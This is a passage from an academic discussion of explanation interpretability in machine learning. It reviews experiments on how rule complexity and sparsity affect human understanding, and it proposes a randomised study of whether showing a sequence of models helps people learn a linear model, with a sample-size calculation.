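Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of rule sets in three ways. The rules described the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted what the rules would recommend, checked whether a suggested recommendation followed from the rules, or decided whether a change in the facts would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept 367. Most of the others had failed practice questions.

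| Change to the rules | Extra time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not significant |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "rainy and grumpy, or calm". Each one slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined these concepts separately and referred to them by name, even though this made the lines shorter.

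None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and excluded many of the people who would have struggled most. The results therefore show what slows careful readers down, but may understate how often complexity makes other people answer wrongly.

### Sparsity as a proxy for effort

Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort it requires, but find that the formulas researchers use measure its size. The experiment with aliens shows that effort and size can differ, since adding one concept can slow people down more than adding several lines.

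Effort also depends on what the reader already knows. The old estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind refers to meaningful units. Lage and colleagues give the example of "CIAFBINSA", which is nine letters but only three items to someone who recognises the agencies. Similarly, a doctor may find a model with ten familiar measurements easier than one with four unfamiliar ratios. Some experts who were shown SHAP plots in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) wanted more information about single features, while another called the plot "too difficult for me".

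Some people may want a larger model. Lage and colleagues cite Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) and Elomaa (2017) as finding that larger models are sometimes more interpretable. One possible reason is that a larger model is easier to justify. A doctor may find a diagnosis more convincing if the rule behind it mentions every symptom a colleague would ask about, even if a shorter rule is equally accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest that people in their study who saw eight facts about an apartment may have distrusted a model that used only two, because nobody had told them that the other six would barely improve it.

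A convincing explanation can lead people to rely on a model too much. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Bussone and others in which very detailed explanations from a clinical system increased both trust and over-reliance, while short explanations or none reduced both. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues similarly found that analysts were less confident when attributions were sparser. That lower confidence may have been appropriate, since explanations had not made the analysts measurably more accurate.

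A preference for larger models is therefore weak evidence that people understand them better. It does show that a developer can remove something people need, such as a feature they expect to see or an explanation of why it is missing. Feature count is a practical limit during fitting because a computer can calculate it. But if a model with four features and one with eight predict equally well, the count gives the developer only a first guess about which one people will understand.

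### A study of model sequences

The framework of interpretable paths assumes that people find a model easier to understand if they reach it through a series of reasonably accurate smaller models. An experiment could test this with a linear model that estimates the age of an imaginary animal from five measurements. The measurements would have neutral names and be correlated with one another. One would have a negative coefficient despite being positively correlated with age, like weight in the child example.

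Every participant would see the same 20 training cases and the model's estimate for each, and would have the same total study time. The researchers would assign people at random to four groups:

1. **Sequence.** People see five models in turn, from one measurement to all five, with the change at each step highlighted.
2. **Final model.** People see only the model with all five coefficients.
3. **Attribution chart.** People see a bar chart for each training case, with Shapley values computed by independent replacement.
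4. **Predictions only.** People see the cases and estimates without an explanation.

Because the model is linear, all three explanations describe it exactly, so differences between the groups can't come from poor fidelity.

People would predict the model's estimates for 20 new cases. The explanations would be hidden, because adding the bars for a new case to the average gives the answer. The main outcome would be each person's average absolute error. Afterwards, people would state whether each measurement raises or lowers the estimate when the others stay fixed, to identify anyone who predicts well using the wrong rule.

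Half the new cases should break the usual correlations. In the child example, someone who remembers only the first step, $1.27 \cdot \text{height}$, makes an error of just 0.09 for a child with a height and weight of 1. For a child with a height of 1 and a weight of −1, the full model gives 3.06, so the error is 1.79. With only ordinary cases, we might therefore not notice that someone never learned the later steps.

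The two main comparisons would be between the sequence and the final model, and between the sequence and the charts. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{0.8})^2}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations of people's average errors, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false positive, each $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution, and the chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$ is 80%. With $\alpha = 0.025$ for each of the two comparisons and $d = 0.3$, this gives about 210 people per group, or 840 in total. A difference of 0.3 means that the average person in the better group outperforms about 62% of the other group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 1,900 people. With only 50 per group, as in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, even a single comparison at the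 usual 5% level would reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 or more.

The researchers should recruit about 1,000 people and give them an attention check *before* assigning them to groups. If people had to pass practice questions about the explanation they were assigned, the hardest explanation would lose the most participants, and the results from those who remained would make it look better than it was.

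A fifth group of another 210 people could see a sequence that ends in the same model but has much less accurate intermediate models. If this group did as well as the first, any benefit of the sequence would come from learning one coefficient at a time, and the accuracy of the intermediate models would be a poor predictor of how well people learn.
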